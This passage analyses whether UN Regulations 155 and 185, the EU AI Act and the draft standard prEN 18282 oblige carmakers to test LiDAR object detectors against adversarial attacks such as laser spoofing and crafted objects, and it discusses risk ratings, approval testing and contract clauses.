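A manufacturer can choose not to follow a standard, but it can't sell a car that fails a mandatory approval. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and each vehicle type must then meet separate requirements.

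The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for the vehicle type, considering every threat listed in an annex "as well as any other relevant risk", and must implement proportionate mitigations. Before approval, it must do "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that its security measures work.

Most of the threats in the annex concern servers, software updates, messages and stored data. Two entries might reach an attack on a LiDAR from outside:

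| Entry | Wording in brief | Roadside laser | Tape on the sensor | Crafted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 32.1 | Manipulating the information a sensor collects | Probably covered | Covered | Debatable |

Entry 16.3 belongs to a group on connectivity, alongside remote keys and telematics, so it may have been written with wireless communication in mind. But a laser that injects false echoes does interfere with a sensor. UNECE's listed mitigation for the entry, security controls for "systems that have remote access", would not counter this attack. If the listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate one.

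Entry 32.1 gives the example of someone using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor correctly measures the magnetic field, which the attacker has changed without breaking into any software. By analogy, the entry would cover a box placed beside a parked car, because the LiDAR also measures the box correctly. But the magnet hides the gearbox's true state from the sensor, whereas the box leaves the parked car in full view and the error occurs in the detector. The entry also appears under "Physical manipulation of systems", and the attacker places the box without touching the driverless car.

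A United Kingdom proposal to amend the annex would leave this unresolved. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises the April 2026 text as covering false messages, injected code, unauthorised access and similar risks, but not what a vehicle perceives.

The exact wording of the annex matters less because manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. In the worked example under ISO/SAE 21434, the crafted-object threat received the highest risk value. A manufacturer that has recorded such a rating can hardly tell the approval authority that the risk is irrelevant.

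### What the manufacturer has to test

UNECE requires manufacturers to test their security measures, but the detector may not be one of them. If a manufacturer relies on adversarial training to resist adversarial objects, it has to attack the trained detector with such objects to show that it resists them. If the manufacturer relies on radar to trigger braking when the LiDAR misses a car, it could delete the car's bounding box from the detector's output and check that the vehicle stops. That would be a reasonable test of the radar, but it would not use an adversarial point cloud.

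The manufacturer might also decide that a risk is too small to justify any mitigation. It could give a low rating to an attack that needs a copy of the detector and months of computation, leaving nothing to test. The approval authority can object, since it must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive or the mitigations are not proportionate. But the regulation doesn't specify how robust a detector should be, so the authority would have to base its objection on its own judgement.

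The authority or its technical service also has to test a sample of the documented measures on a vehicle. It should focus on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high, so the manufacturer influences what is tested. With the ratings from the worked example (5 for an everyday object, 4 for the laser and 3 for a calculated object), an authority might well test the first two attacks and skip the third, which most resembles the research on adversarial perturbations.

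After approval, the manufacturer must report new attacks at least once a year and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. A manufacturer relying on CARLO, for instance, would have had to report attacks that use newer lasers, which can inject far more false points than CARLO was designed to handle.

UNECE also requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attempted and successful attacks. If a car stored only the LiDAR detector's bounding boxes, investigators could not tell a laser attack from an ordinary missed detection, so the car would also need to save some of the point clouds.

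### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must maintain a safety management system and present a safety case showing that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

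CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). According to a United Nations notification (2026), the regulation takes effect on its specified date for every party to the underlying agreement, except those that have objected or declared that they will not apply it then.

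CLEPA describes the regulation as technology-neutral, so that it can apply to different functions and vehicle designs. A mandatory test for one type of sensor would fit badly with that approach. But the duty to show the absence of unreasonable risk is broad and could cover attacks. If a safety case is incomplete without security, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* argued in 2020, a manufacturer that knows about the published laser experiments should explain why they don't undermine its case. The manufacturer could cite its approval under Regulation No. 155, but that would return the question to the cybersecurity team.

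This matters most for attacks that look like accidents. An assessor could accept road tests as evidence that the detector rarely misses a stopped car by accident, and still ask about deliberate attempts to hide one. If the manufacturer answers with a feasibility rating, which scores the effort an attack would take, the assessor has to combine that score with the measured frequency of accidental misses. The three older standards contain no rule for doing this.

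### The EU's AI Act and vehicles

European agencies studied adversarial examples before there was any law on them. In their 2021 study of driverless cars, ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covered adversarial machine learning, physical attacks based on AI and possible attack scenarios. In 2023, ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* reviewed the main standards organisations' work on AI security in general.

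In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which addresses adversarial attacks more directly than any other binding text discussed here. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion".

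The EU AI Act applies hardly any of its requirements for high-risk systems directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle legislation. Pavlitska and colleagues leave out this exception when they present automated driving as a high-risk application for which the Act mandates robustness. A carmaker can read the robustness requirements in Article 15 as a sign of what future vehicle rules may contain, but it doesn't have to comply with the article to get a car approved.

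### The draft standard prEN 18282

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, to help providers comply with Article 15(5). The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

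The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Twenty extra LiDAR points near a car would meet this definition. Using a laser to remove nearly all the points from a window 20 degrees wide would not, because the perturbation is too large. It may still count as model evasion, which CEN-CENELEC defines more broadly as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A note adds that attackers can select adversarial examples as well as craft them, which would cover a pedestrian who picks up an umbrella because it happens to confuse the detector.

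Under ISO/SAE 21434, it was unclear which property a crafted object compromises when every measurement is correct. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so a list of boxes that leaves out a parked car lacks integrity because it is incomplete. The draft also uses the term *model flaws* for weaknesses in a model's design that attackers exploit but that exist independently of external attacks. A detector's failure to account for occlusion would qualify, even if no one could find a natural trigger for it.

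The draft's treatment of risk will be harder to apply to cars. CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity risk in terms of the magnitude of a loss and the probability of an incident. This requires an estimate of how often people will attack, which driving data cannot supply. The definition of probability also accepts subjective and qualitative estimates, so a manufacturer might substitute its attack feasibility rating, although that rating measures how easy an attack is rather than how often it will happen.

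The draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Another part covers adversarial testing, including choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows.

What the attacker is assumed to know can decide a test's result, as it did when Chandorkar and colleagues attacked PointPillars with and without access to its gradients. A provider that assumed an attacker without gradient access could truthfully report that its detector had passed. An assessor should therefore ask for results under both assumptions, especially if the detector's design is public.

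If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a system, the draft also allows the provider to use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A supplier could reasonably argue this for certified robustness, which becomes impractical for distant cars with few LiDAR points. The argument would be weak for gradient attacks on recorded scans, which researchers have run on ordinary computers with public software.

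### Where an obligation can arise

As of December 2026, none of these standards or laws expressly requires a carmaker to test a LiDAR detector against adversarial point clouds. The draft European standard has the most explicit provisions on adversarial testing, but it is unfinished and supports an article that doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. UL 4600 mentions the vulnerability but isn't legally binding.

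Regulation No. 155 can indirectly require a manufacturer to test its defenses against adversarial attacks. The manufacturer first has to identify the attack as a relevant risk. If it then relies on the detector's own robustness to reduce that risk, or on software that checks point clouds for tampering, it must test whether the measure works. For the roadside laser, realistic evidence would include tests with a real laser, because an edited file may not reproduce what the sensor records. For the crafted object, the manufacturer could first test simulated shapes on recorded scans, then build the most damaging ones.

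A carmaker could create a clearer duty by writing the adversarial testing clause of prEN 18282 into its contract with the detector's supplier. CEN-CENELEC allows organisations to apply the draft standard to AI systems that the EU AI Act does not classify as high-risk. The contract would need to specify what the clause leaves to the parties: which attacks to run, how many points or frustums they may change, whether the attacker has access to the detector's gradients, and how many stopped cars the detector may miss.
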